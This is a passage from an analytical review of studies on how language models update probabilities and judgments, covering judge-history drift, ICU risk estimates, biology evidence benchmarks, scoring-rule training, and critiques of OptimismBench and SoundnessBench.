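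Other work fits the idea that doing a task can inflate confidence in the result. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a chatbot that played a game like Pictionary badly and overestimated how well it had done. But on the software repairs, several Sonnet models became better at separating their successes from their failures when the researchers asked them to review the finished work. They apparently had the evidence earlier but had not used it well.

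### Verdicts on other people's work

Companies also use language models as judges, often with many items in a single conversation, so a model's earlier verdicts remain in its context. In 2026, a researcher tested whether these verdicts influence later ones, using 12 models and about 84,000 calls. The models answered yes or no to whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether an online comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

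A model's earlier verdicts are hardly evidence about the next item. If a model has just rejected five programs with security holes, the sixth is usually no more likely to have one. A long run of rejections might suggest, though, that the whole batch comes from a careless programmer, or show how strict a standard the user wants. But a reasoner who inferred the quality of the batch would learn more from fifty verdicts than from five. If it started with no idea of the pass rate, it would give the next item a 1 in 7 chance of passing after five straight rejections, and a 1 in 52 chance after fifty.

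The size of the shift, however, was essentially unrelated to the number of earlier verdicts, and five shifted the models' answers as much as fifty. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the history changed the model's most common answer. The effect was larger where the model had wavered between yes and no when judging the item without a history.

For each item, the researcher calculated how much the history changed the share of answers that matched the history's most common verdict. The average absolute change was 0.169 after mostly "no" histories and 0.111 after mostly "yes" histories, a ratio of 1.52. The researcher concluded that models drift towards the most common verdict in the conversation, and that negative histories have a stronger effect.

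The ratio of sizes holds up, but the direction doesn't. With the sign included, the average was +0.053 after "yes" histories, so "yes" became more common. It was −0.113 after "no" histories, so by the same definition "no" became less common. The individual cases fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" in all ten trials when judging it alone, but approved it in all ten after ten mostly negative verdicts. The researcher also measured the probability of "yes" directly in code reviews, and it rose after both kinds of history in GPT-4.1 Nano and in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

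A run of rejections changed later verdicts more than a run of approvals did, but it seems to have made the models more lenient on average. One possible reason is a contrast effect, in which a borderline comment looks mild beside several vile ones. Another is that the probability of a "yes" sometimes had more room to rise than to fall. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of only 13% when it judged each piece of code alone, so almost any disturbance would push the probability up.

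Much of the effect comes from the model having judged anything before, whichever way its verdicts went. An even mixture of earlier verdicts shifted the scores nearly as much as a run of "no" verdicts, by −0.101 against −0.113. When the researcher replaced the verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France, the shift in code reviews shrank from 0.30 to 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 in Llama.

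This also weakens a follow-up test that varied where the negative verdicts appeared. Putting five negative verdicts at the start, at the end or throughout a conversation of 50 verdicts produced almost identical shifts, of 0.36 to 0.39. But the other 45 verdicts were evenly mixed, and mixed verdicts alone produced an average shift of about 0.38 in the same two models on the same code, so the five negative ones may have added nothing.

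### The word "no" and the idea of rejection

If negative histories really do have the larger effect, the cause could be the word "no", which may be an unusually easy answer to give, or rejection itself, if training has taught models to be cautious. In most of the experiment, the word and rejection always occurred together.

The researcher separated them by changing the question from whether the code was ready for use to whether the user should reject it, so that "no" now meant approval. "No" histories should still have the larger effect if the word itself matters, but "yes" histories should have it if rejection matters.

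In GPT-4.1 Nano, "no" histories had 1.41 times the effect of "yes" histories with the original question and 1.12 times with the reversed one. In Llama, the ratio fell from 1.11 to 0.98. GPT-4.1 Nano's results weakly suggest that the word "no" has the stronger effect, while Llama's weakly suggest that rejection does, whichever word expresses it. But each model judged only 21 pieces of code, and none of the four ratios was statistically distinguishable from 1. The design is good but needs many more items.

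Other researchers have found that models lean towards "no" even without a history. Daniel Braun tested whether models share the human habit of agreeing with survey statements and found that they tended to answer "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found a similar bias in moral dilemmas, where most of the models they tested gave different advice depending on how the question was worded. After comparing base models with chat models, they concluded that the bias probably came from post-training.

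A constant lean of this kind is a level bias, but it can look like uneven updating if a researcher records only yes-or-no answers. For example, a model might put a patient's chance of recovery at 60% and say "yes" only above 70%. Good news that doubles the odds takes it to 75%, and its answer changes to "yes". Bad news that halves the odds takes it to 43%, and its answer stays "no". The model seems to respond only to good news. Had it started at 75%, it would have seemed to respond only to bad news. Asking for probabilities avoids the problem because they show that the two updates are the same size in log-odds.

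### Why the directions differ

In the advice experiment, models responded too strongly to opposing advice, while in the long software tasks, their confidence rose when it should have fallen. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of news. A second opinion on a city's latitude is good news only in the sense that it agrees with the model's answer, whereas a successful repair is an outcome people want. The verdict experiment should not be grouped with either result, because the earlier verdicts carried almost no information about the next item and the direction of their effect is in doubt.

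A model's bias toward its own work might connect the first two. During a long repair, the conversation fills with the model's own work, and Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence rises when it can see its own answer. A researcher could test this by showing a model the same half-finished repair as someone else's work and asking how likely it is to succeed. If the estimates stopped climbing, a bias toward its own work would be a better explanation than a bias toward good news.

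The contract results are harder to explain that way. The news of failure came from outside and was stated plainly, yet GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions. A smaller response was appropriate, though, because failing at one program is weaker evidence about the next program than an adviser's opinion is about the question being asked. Only the advice experiment specified how strong its evidence was, so only it can show that a model updated too much.

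## Evidence about patients and evidence from biology experiments

A language model that assists doctors would have to revise its view of a patient many times a day, as they do. In one hospital experiment, a small model raised its estimate of danger much more when a patient's measurements worsened than it lowered it when they improved. If the good and bad evidence were equally strong, this is a bad-news asymmetry, the reverse of optimism. A set of biology questions offers a comparison, since few people would hope for or fear the answers, and makes it easier to judge whether an update is the right size.

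### Worse and better breathing measurements

Zeng and Zhang used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in each patient's first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need one within 24 hours. They then took 4,545 pairs of consecutive points, kept the earlier measurements and the model's earlier estimate fixed, and invented the later measurements. In one version, the patient breathed faster, had less oxygen in the blood and needed more supplementary oxygen. In the other, each measurement changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, within physiological limits.

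| Strength | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen, points | Extra oxygen, litres per minute | Rise in risk after worsening, points | Fall in risk after improvement, points | Headroom asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 16.4 | 11.7 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 | 2 | 30.9 | 18.7 | 0.061 |
| Strong | 14 | 7 | 4 | 45.2 | 25.6 | 0.158 |

The last column is the share of the headroom that the rise used up minus the share that the fall used up. A positive figure means a stronger response to worsening.

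All these results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that answered without written reasoning. Zeng and Zhang tested seven other models in another part of the study, but not on this question. Qwen3-8B responded to the content of the measurements, not just to receiving more text. When the prompt only repeated the old measurements, 97% of its estimates did not change. Worsening measurements raised the estimate in more than 97% of cases, while improving measurements lowered it in 87% to 92%.

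### What an even-handed model would do

The headroom figures need a benchmark, because a Bayesian with no bias does not score zero on them. Suppose worsening multiplies the odds of needing a ventilator by ten and improvement divides them by ten:

| Starting risk | After worsening | After improvement | Headroom asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.6% | 1.1% | −0.42 |
| 30% | 81.1% | 4.1% | −0.13 |
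| 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0 |
| 70% | 95.9% | 18.9% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 47.4% | 0.42 |

An even-handed model should therefore seem to favour improvement in low-risk patients and worsening in high-risk ones. Zeng and Zhang split the strong condition into four groups by starting risk. The asymmetries were 0.324, 0.046, 0.036 and 0.067, from the lowest-risk group to the highest.

Under the benchmark, the lowest group's figure should be negative, but it is the largest positive figure of the four. A model would score about 0.32 if, for example, it started at 20%, rose to 86% after worsening and fell only to 10% after improvement. On Turing's scale of evidence, the rise is 13.9 decibans and the fall is 3.5.

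The upper groups are less telling. Zeng and Zhang don't give the boundaries between the groups, but any group that lies mostly above 50% should have a positive figure without any bias. By the benchmark above, 0.067 would even be low for patients who started at 70% or more. (Stronger evidence would shrink the expected figure, so this doesn't prove a bias in the other direction.)

Most of the overall asymmetry therefore comes from patients the model already considered fairly safe. If the four groups cover all the cases, an overall figure of 0.158 implies that the lowest group contains 35% to 42% of them and accounts for about four fifths of the asymmetry.

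The breakdown also rules out the simpler explanation that the model is even-handed and only seems to favour worsening because the average mixes different patients. Such a mixture can have this effect on both scales, because low-risk patients raise the average in percentage points and high-risk patients raise the average in headroom. But the lowest-risk group would then have a negative asymmetry, and it does not.

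Zeng and Zhang don't report their results in log-odds, but the averages give a rough idea of them. An estimate can't fall by more than its starting value or rise by more than its distance from 100%, so the average starting risk must have been between 25.6% and 54.8%. A single starting risk of 40% comes close to reproducing all three headroom figures. From 40%, the three rises would be 2.9, 5.6 and 9.4 decibans and the three falls 2.3, 3.9 and 6.0, so worsening would have the larger effect even in the subtle condition. But from 30%, the strong fall would be larger than the strong rise, at 9.6 decibans compared with 8.5. The averages alone can't show whether worsening or improvement has the larger effect, which is why the lowest group matters so much.

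A tendency to avoid very low numbers could also contribute. If a model rarely gives a risk below 10%, good news about a patient whose estimated risk is 15% can barely lower its estimate, even if the model interprets the news correctly. Asking for the risk in cases per thousand would show how much of the result depends on this.

### Are matched measurements equally strong evidence?

Hospital charts that give more points to more dangerous measurements give some idea of how much a change in each direction means. The chart in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) as an emergency department predictor* gives no points for 12 to 20 breaths a minute or for a blood oxygen level of 96% or more. It gives three points, the maximum for one measurement, for 25 or more breaths a minute, for 8 or fewer, and for an oxygen level of 91% or less.

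A patient who takes 16 breaths a minute and has an oxygen level of 97% scores zero. The strong worsening takes the patient to 30 breaths and 90%, which scores six, but no improvement can take the score below zero. A patient at 30 breaths and 88% already scores six. Worsening adds nothing because both measurements already have the maximum points, while the strong improvement takes the patient to 16 breaths and 95%, which scores one.

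By this chart, the same change is much stronger evidence when it is bad news about a patient who seems well or good news about one who is very ill. A model that weighed the evidence this way would respond to worsening more than the benchmark predicts in the lowest-risk group, and less than it predicts in the highest-risk group. This is broadly the pattern in Zeng and Zhang's four groups. The chart is only a rough guide, because it wasn't designed to predict who needs a ventilator and because further worsening is dangerous even when it adds no points.

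The limits of the human body also make the improvements smaller. Blood oxygen can't exceed 100%, so a patient at 97% can gain only three of the seven points in the strong condition. A patient who receives no extra oxygen can't receive less. That second limit may matter more. In *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022) studied 31,590 hospital stays for respiratory disease and found that the amount of oxygen a patient was receiving predicted death or intensive care better than blood oxygen did. They also treated high and low breathing rates separately, because both mean greater risk.

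Zeng and Zhang make a similar allowance elsewhere in their study. When they checked whether a revision agreed with the real records, they counted a breathing rate as worse the further it was above or below the range of 12 to 20 breaths per minute. By that rule, some of their invented "improvements" in breathing rate could count as deterioration.

Diagnostic tests provide cleaner evidence because medical studies have measured the accuracy of many of them. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the chance of a disease before a test, after a positive result (bad news for the patient) and after a negative one, 100 times per case. In the pneumonia case, the median estimate rose from 72% to 95% after a positive result and fell to 25% after a negative one. The two updates were almost equal,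 at 8.7 and 8.9 decibans. In a case of suspected heart disease, the median rose from 3% to 69% after a positive result, when the correct answer was between 2% and 11%. After a negative result it was 5%, slightly higher than before the test.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these cases are too few to establish a general tendency. They also share a weakness with Zeng and Zhang's experiment, because bad news always supported the answer "yes" in both studies and neither team reworded the question to check for a bias towards answering "yes".

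### Caution about missed deterioration

Missing a deterioration can kill a patient, while a false alarm mostly wastes time and money. A model might therefore have learned to give bad news more weight. But that caution belongs in the decision about when to act, not in the probability. If a missed deterioration is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, a doctor should act whenever the risk exceeds 10%. If the model has also inflated the risk, the harm of a miss is counted twice, and the doctor will act on some patients whose true risk is below 10%.

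Unequal costs do not necessarily produce uneven updates, either. Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty equal to the squared distance between its stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 otherwise. To discourage missed cases, the developer multiplies the penalty by four whenever the patient deteriorates. The answer with the lowest expected penalty is then too high by a constant factor:

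stated odds = 4 × true odds

If the true risk is 20%, the best answer is 50%. This model has a level bias but no asymmetry, like the model that always doubled the odds of the venture's success, so this kind of caution cannot explain the result in Zeng and Zhang's lowest-risk group.

Caution could produce an asymmetry if the model inflated an estimate that was already too high each time it revised it. Repeating the old measurements should then also have raised the estimate, but it hardly ever did. This evidence is not conclusive, because the prompt asked the model to keep or revise its earlier assessment, and a model that kept it may have just copied the number.

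On the real, unaltered records, the model's estimates averaged 9.5 points higher when it saw its previous assessment than when it judged the same patient afresh. The rise was 10.0 points in a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure. Responding too weakly to improvement would cause this upward drift, but so could other effects of seeing an earlier estimate.

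If caution were a general habit of medical models, it should also appear in triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service on 60 written cases. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 65% of its responses to cases that needed no doctor. Those two figures are weak evidence about caution, because an error about the most urgent cases can only be towards less urgency, and the reverse holds for the least urgent. The borderline cases, for which doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable, are more informative. The service chose the less urgent level for these 61% of the time.

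The service's responses to reassuring findings are also evidence against a general reluctance to accept good news. For the cases that needed no doctor, adding measurements and test results raised the share of correct recommendations from 5% to 66%. Most of the missed emergencies were responses to a severe asthma attack that mentioned a worrying rise in carbon dioxide and then explained it away. In those responses, the service reacted too weakly to bad news about breathing, in contrast to Zeng and Zhang's result. But the emergencies covered only two illnesses, and recommending a level of care is different from estimating a risk.

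Other recent models do not consistently err towards caution. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about respiratory illness. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of responses and too much in 5.3%. The figures were 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1.

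However, training can make a model lean this way. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* describes a model for children's emergency departments whose training rewarded safer errors. It missed fewer of some kinds of urgent case than a model based on structured data, but assigned more children to a higher level of care than they needed. It still recognised only 38.2% of the most urgent cases. Treating some errors as worse than others is therefore a plausible reason for a high average estimate, but a poor explanation for an uneven response to new measurements.

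### Biology results with little at stake

For most people, it is neither good nor bad news if a cancer drug raises the activity of an obscure gene in one line of laboratory cells. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from about 96,000 questions about results like this. The questions cover the effects of drugs on gene activity, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

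Each question is about a hypothesis that a real experiment has tested. The model doesn't see that experiment's result. It reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is correct. The researchers asked for this probability again after each result, so they could measure every update separately.

Each update is expressed as a weight of evidence, which is its change in log-odds, measured in Turing's decibans. A move from 40% to 60% has a weight of 3.5 decibans, and the reverse move has a weight of −3.5.

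On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after refuting ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. Igoe and colleagues compare the sizes of these updates between models, but they don't test whether supporting and refuting results moved a model equally. Such a test would have to account for the two kinds of result differing in strength. For example, a result counts as supporting if disabling a gene slows the cells' growth by at least 0.5 on a standard scale, but as refuting if disabling it speeds growth by more than 0.25. The questions about genetic variants have no refuting results.

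In one experiment, though, the researchers matched the supporting and refuting results in strength. They took the clearest supporting result for a hypothesis and reversed its direction. If a related experiment had found that a drug raised a gene's activity, the altered version reported an equally large fall with the same statistical significance. The researchers gave each model the supporting result alone, the refuting result alone and then both together.

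For Qwen3-30B, an open model from the same family as Zeng and Zhang's, the combined update differed from the sum of the two separate updates by an average of 7.5 decibans without written reasoning and 2.9 with it. The average difference was 1.6 decibans for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

A small discrepancy means that a model combines evidence consistently, but it may still weigh supporting and refuting evidence differently. Suppose a supporting result moves a model's estimate by 6 decibans and an equally strong refuting result moves it by −3. If the two together move it by 3, the discrepancy is zero even though the model gives refuting evidence half the weight. Reporting the average size of the supporting and refuting updates separately for each model would answer the question better, and the same experiment already provides the data.

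Even two results that are equal in size and opposite in direction may not be equally strong evidence. The alternative to "the drug raises this gene's activity" is usually that the drug has no effect, not that it lowers the activity. A fall in a related experiment counts against both possibilities, so it may help less in deciding between them than an equally large rise would.

EDB-Bio also differs from the hospital experiment in its models, questions and evidence, so it is not a neutral control in the sense used in the human studies. A closer control would give Qwen3-8B the same table of changing numbers but describe them as readings from a machine that might switch to another mode.

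### A slope for overreaction

Zeng and Zhang's altered patients never existed, so nobody can know whether they would have needed a ventilator. Their experiment can therefore show that two responses differ in size, but not which one is wrong. Every hypothesis in EDB-Bio has a known answer, so Igoe and colleagues could check the models' updates against it.

They sorted each model's updates into five groups by weight of evidence. For each group, they calculated the odds that the hypothesis was correct. They compared these with the odds after updates close to zero, among cases with similar starting probabilities. Plotting this change in the real odds against the change in the model's odds gives a line whose slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the model overreacts.

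For example, a model that moves from 50% to 91% has raised the odds tenfold, or by 10 decibans. If its slope is 0.13, the outcomes justify a rise of only 1.3 decibans, to about 57%. Qwen3-30B without written reasoning had this slope, so its updates were about eight times too large. All the other models also had slopes below 1, so they overreacted too. The evidence still moved Qwen3-30B towards the correct answer, by an average of 4.4 decibans after 16 results. This was further than any other model moved, but Qwen3-30B's probabilities were the least accurate.

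Part of this overreaction is probably noise. Most of the models give slightly different answers each time, and the researchers took only one answer at each step. These random changes are unrelated to the outcome, so they flatten the line and make overreaction look stronger, as random mistakes did in Gao and colleagues' forecasting experiment. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Qwen3-30B that always gave the same answer to the same prompt still had a slope of 0.41.

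The slope combines rises and falls. A model that gave supporting results twice their proper weight and refuting results exactly the right weight would have a slope of 0.5 for rises and 1 for falls, but a single line fitted to both would have a slope somewhere in between. Fitting separate lines would test for uneven updating, as it does for stock analysts. Igoe and colleagues have published the models' individual predictions, so other researchers could do this.

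### Training on a score that rewards honesty

The extra factor of four in the penalty for missed deterioration made exaggeration the best strategy. Without that factor, the squared penalty is a proper scoring rule, which means that the honest probability is always the best answer. If a hypothesis has a 70% chance of being correct, an answer of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Answers of 90% and 50% both raise it to 0.25. The average of this squared penalty is called the Brier score, and lower is better.

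Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B, which they call Ibis0, on proper scoring rules. Two of them state a probability in words, one after written reasoning and one without it. The third, a classifier, has a single numerical output in place of text. All three became much more accurate:

| Model | Brier score | Overreaction slope | Discrepancy on matched pairs, decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
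| Qwen3-30B, no written reasoning | 0.334 | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | 0.193 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.41 | 4.2 |

Half of the hypotheses are correct, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored worse, at 0.277 and 0.288, mainly because their probabilities were too low. They were still fairly good at ranking correct hypotheses above incorrect ones. A correction that shifts and stretches each model's log-odds, without changing the ranking within a field, improved their scores to 0.200 and 0.206.

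Low probabilities may have been reasonable outside the benchmark. In the original data, only about 9% of drug-effect measurements were significant, and cancer cells needed the gene in about 10% of the pairs tested. Because the researchers chose the questions so that half of the hypotheses were correct, a model that knew how rare such effects usually are would start too low. The slope avoids this level bias by comparing updates from similar starting points.

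Training without written reasoning raised the slope from 0.13 to 0.89, and chance could explain the remaining gap from 1. The classifier gave the most accurate probabilities but still overreacted substantially. Its training scored each answer against the outcome but never compared its answers before and after a new result, so accurate forecasts didn't guarantee updates of the right size.

A proper scoring rule penalises any departure from the honest probability, including one caused by giving good news too much weight. It should therefore reduce any asymmetry between good and bad news, but Igoe and colleagues did not measure that asymmetry before or after training. The benefit may also be limited to familiar subjects. When they trained the classifier on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration (how well its probabilities matched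 the outcomes), but almost none of the improvement in telling correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. Half of the hypotheses were correct in every field, which may have made the calibration improvement easier to transfer.

The same training could help explain the hospital result. The intensive-care records show which patients needed a ventilator, so researchers could train Qwen3-8B on those outcomes with a proper scoring rule and then repeat the test with altered measurements. If the model still responded more to worsening, that would probably be because worsening is stronger evidence than improvement. If the difference disappeared, the original model probably gave bad news too much weight.

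## Estimates of success before and after chat training

Igoe and colleagues trained a model to state accurate probabilities, but developers train most chat models for other goals too, which could make the models' estimates more optimistic. A benchmark published in July 2026 provides only limited evidence that post-training determines whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic, because its central score measures the consistency of a model's answers rather than their optimism, and only two of its smaller tests concern updates.

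### Sixty scenarios, each with two questions

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) contains 60 short scenarios about exams, businesses, work projects, public policy, health habits and everyday life. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store is thinking of selling online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked for one. The researchers asked 16 models from eight companies to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that the online store becomes profitable. In a separate conversation, they asked for the chance that it does not. They repeated each question five or ten times.

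The two answers should add up to 100. The benchmark's score is

score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. When the researchers tested 17 models in six languages, scores differed much more between models than between languages, so the score reflects a stable property of each model.

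The paper also compared 11 base models with the chat models made from them. Chat training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family.

### Why the score does not measure optimism

Without the brackets, the formula becomes

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping success and failure leaves the result unchanged, so the score can't distinguish a lean towards success from a lean towards failure. A few invented answers show what it does measure:

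| P(success) | P(failure) | Score | P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | +80 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | −80 |
| 60 | 60 | +20 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | +20 | +20 |
| 50 | 70 | +20 | −20 |

A model that always gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero because its estimates are consistent, even though it is far too optimistic for scenarios as uncertain as these. A positive score means a model tends to give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question names. The model could be overestimating success, failure or both, and a general bias towards answering "yes" would be enough to produce a positive score.

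The paper's own examples have this problem. It begins with a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. These answers are inconsistent, and their score of −15 counts as pessimism even though the estimate for success is far higher than the estimate for failure. In a real example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The paper also calls this response pessimistic, because its score is −8.

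Other researchers use such pairs to check consistency. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a model called Jev answered "yes" to both a question and its negation in 31 of 480 pairs, and "no" to both in only one. The paper treats such contradictions as violations of the rules of probability and does not mention optimism. The size of the violation also depended on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 100% by an average of 29 points when the researchers read them from the model's first word, but by 12 points when the model wrote them out. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) also tests consistency, by reversing a claim and every probability attached to it, so that arithmetic alone determines the correct answer.

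Cho and Koshiyama ran a control in which the scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. Every model repeated the figure, and the scores fell to zero. This shows that the models can copy a probability and subtract it from 100, but it does not rule out optimism on questions where they have to estimate the probability themselves.

In another test, the researchers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. This drop was about a third of its score of +10, and they concluded that the warning had removed only part of the bias. But the score is the wrong measure for such a correction, because it would not change if a model lowered all its estimates of success by 10 points and raised all its estimates of failure by 10.

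The formula is even harder to interpret outside probability. In a small study, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, the alternative. Six had negative scores, which the paper describes as caution. The lowest, −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, means only that its two ratings added up to about 30, so it recommended neither option strongly. When the same models rated the importance of opportunities and of risks, all seven scored between +16 and +42, which the paper describes as optimism. But the two ratings don't have to add up to 100, and a model that rated both at 70 would score +40.

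### Comparing success with failure

A more direct measure of the lean is P(success) minus P(failure). Cho and Koshiyama report the average of each answer for six models, from a smaller set of runs, so the difference can be calculated:

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Score | P(success) − P(failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
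| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest score of the six, but it gave success and failure almost the same probability. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this, and write that its score comes from inflating both answers rather than from a lean towards success. They still count it among the 14 optimists. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different averages for this model, which would reduce the difference from 1.5 points to 0.3.)

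Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans towards failure, but no more than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, two models the paper calls optimistic. The three differ by only two points, which could easily be chance. Sonnet differs from the other two in that both its answers are low, while Haiku and Gemini Pro give failure a fairly high probability.

The six models are also much closer together on this measure, with differences that span 10 points compared with 21 for their scores. Raising the probability of success by one point should lower the probability of failure by one point, which changes the difference by two. A 10-point range in the difference therefore means the models disagree by only about 5 points on the chance of success.

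Nobody knows the true chances of success in these scenarios, so a difference of zero isn't necessarily correct. Sonnet's two answers together imply about a 47% chance of success. If 47% of such plans succeed, Sonnet is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. The paper describes Sonnet's estimates of failure as nearly accurate and its estimates of success as too low, but this assumes that the true average is 50%. If it were 43%, the estimates of success would be accurate and the estimates of failure too low. The difference can therefore rank models that answered the same questions, but it can't show which are optimistic.

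### What changes between a base model and its chat version

For the base models and their chat versions, the paper gives only the score:

| Model | Base score | Chat score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
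| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

P(success) − P(failure) cannot be calculated for these models without the two separate averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, post-training raised the sum of the two answers from about 102 to 122. Estimates of success could have risen by 20 points, which would be a move towards optimism. But estimates of failure could have risen by 20 instead, which would be a move towards pessimism, or both could have risen by 10, which would be neither.

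The comparison does show that post-training can greatly change how much probability a model gives to the outcome named in a question. Most of the changes are much larger than the two or three points of uncertainty that the paper reports for a typical score. This matters because users usually ask only whether a plan will succeed or only whether it will fail. If the Llama-3.1-8B chat model inflates both answers equally, its answer to either question will be about 11 points too high.

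Post-training did not reliably make the answers more consistent. The score moved closer to zero in five of the 11 pairs and farther from it in six. Even a score near zero, like that of the Qwen3-14B chat model, may come from large errors that cancel out across the 60 scenarios.

The pattern within families is suggestive, but it comes from only a few models. If each pair were equally likely to move either way, all five Qwen pairs would move in the same direction one time in 16, and all four Llama pairs one time in eight. Models in a family also share much of their training, so the pairs are not independent tests. As with the Llama-2 models in the slot-machine games, the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training.

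Base models are also hard to test this way. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers only 58% to 63% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%. Even a usable number may have little to do with the question. A base model whose answers averaged 33 regardless of the question would score −34, almost exactly what the smallest Llama base model scored. That model's chat version scored 41 points higher, which might mean only that it had learned to answer the question. Similarly, a model whose answers averaged 68 whichever outcome the question named would score +36, as the Gemma chat model did.

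### Estimates that can be checked

To find a level bias, researchers must compare the estimates with a standard. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used expert reviewers' judgments in *SoundnessBench*. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each proposal was methodologically sound. The reviewers had given high marks for soundness to 641 of the papers and low marks to the other 458.

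The models approved 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. Overall, they called 84% of the proposals sound, while the reviewers called 58% sound. This gap is much better evidence of a lean towards favourable answers than the sum of two probabilities. It is still imperfect, because the reviewers read the full papers and may have found flaws that were not visible in the proposals.

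The results also don't match the labels in OptimismBench. GPT-5.4, which OptimismBench labels optimistic, rated 58% of the proposals as sound, almost exactly the same share as the reviewers did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which it labels pessimistic, were far more lenient, approving 81% and 87%. The two results could both be right, because judging a proposal is a different task from estimating whether a shop will make money, but a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its leniency on the other.

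The models' tendency to approve proposals depends heavily on the instructions. When Ho and colleagues told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, average approval of unsound proposals fell from 74% to 20%, but approval of sound ones fell from 92% to 36%. GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal. The stricter prompt mostly raised the threshold for approval and did little to help most of the models tell sound proposals from unsound ones.

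Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate the salaries of 2,004 jobs listed in US government files. On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for similar jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title, from one outside AI to one in AI, the estimates rose by 10.2%, but the files showed that the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

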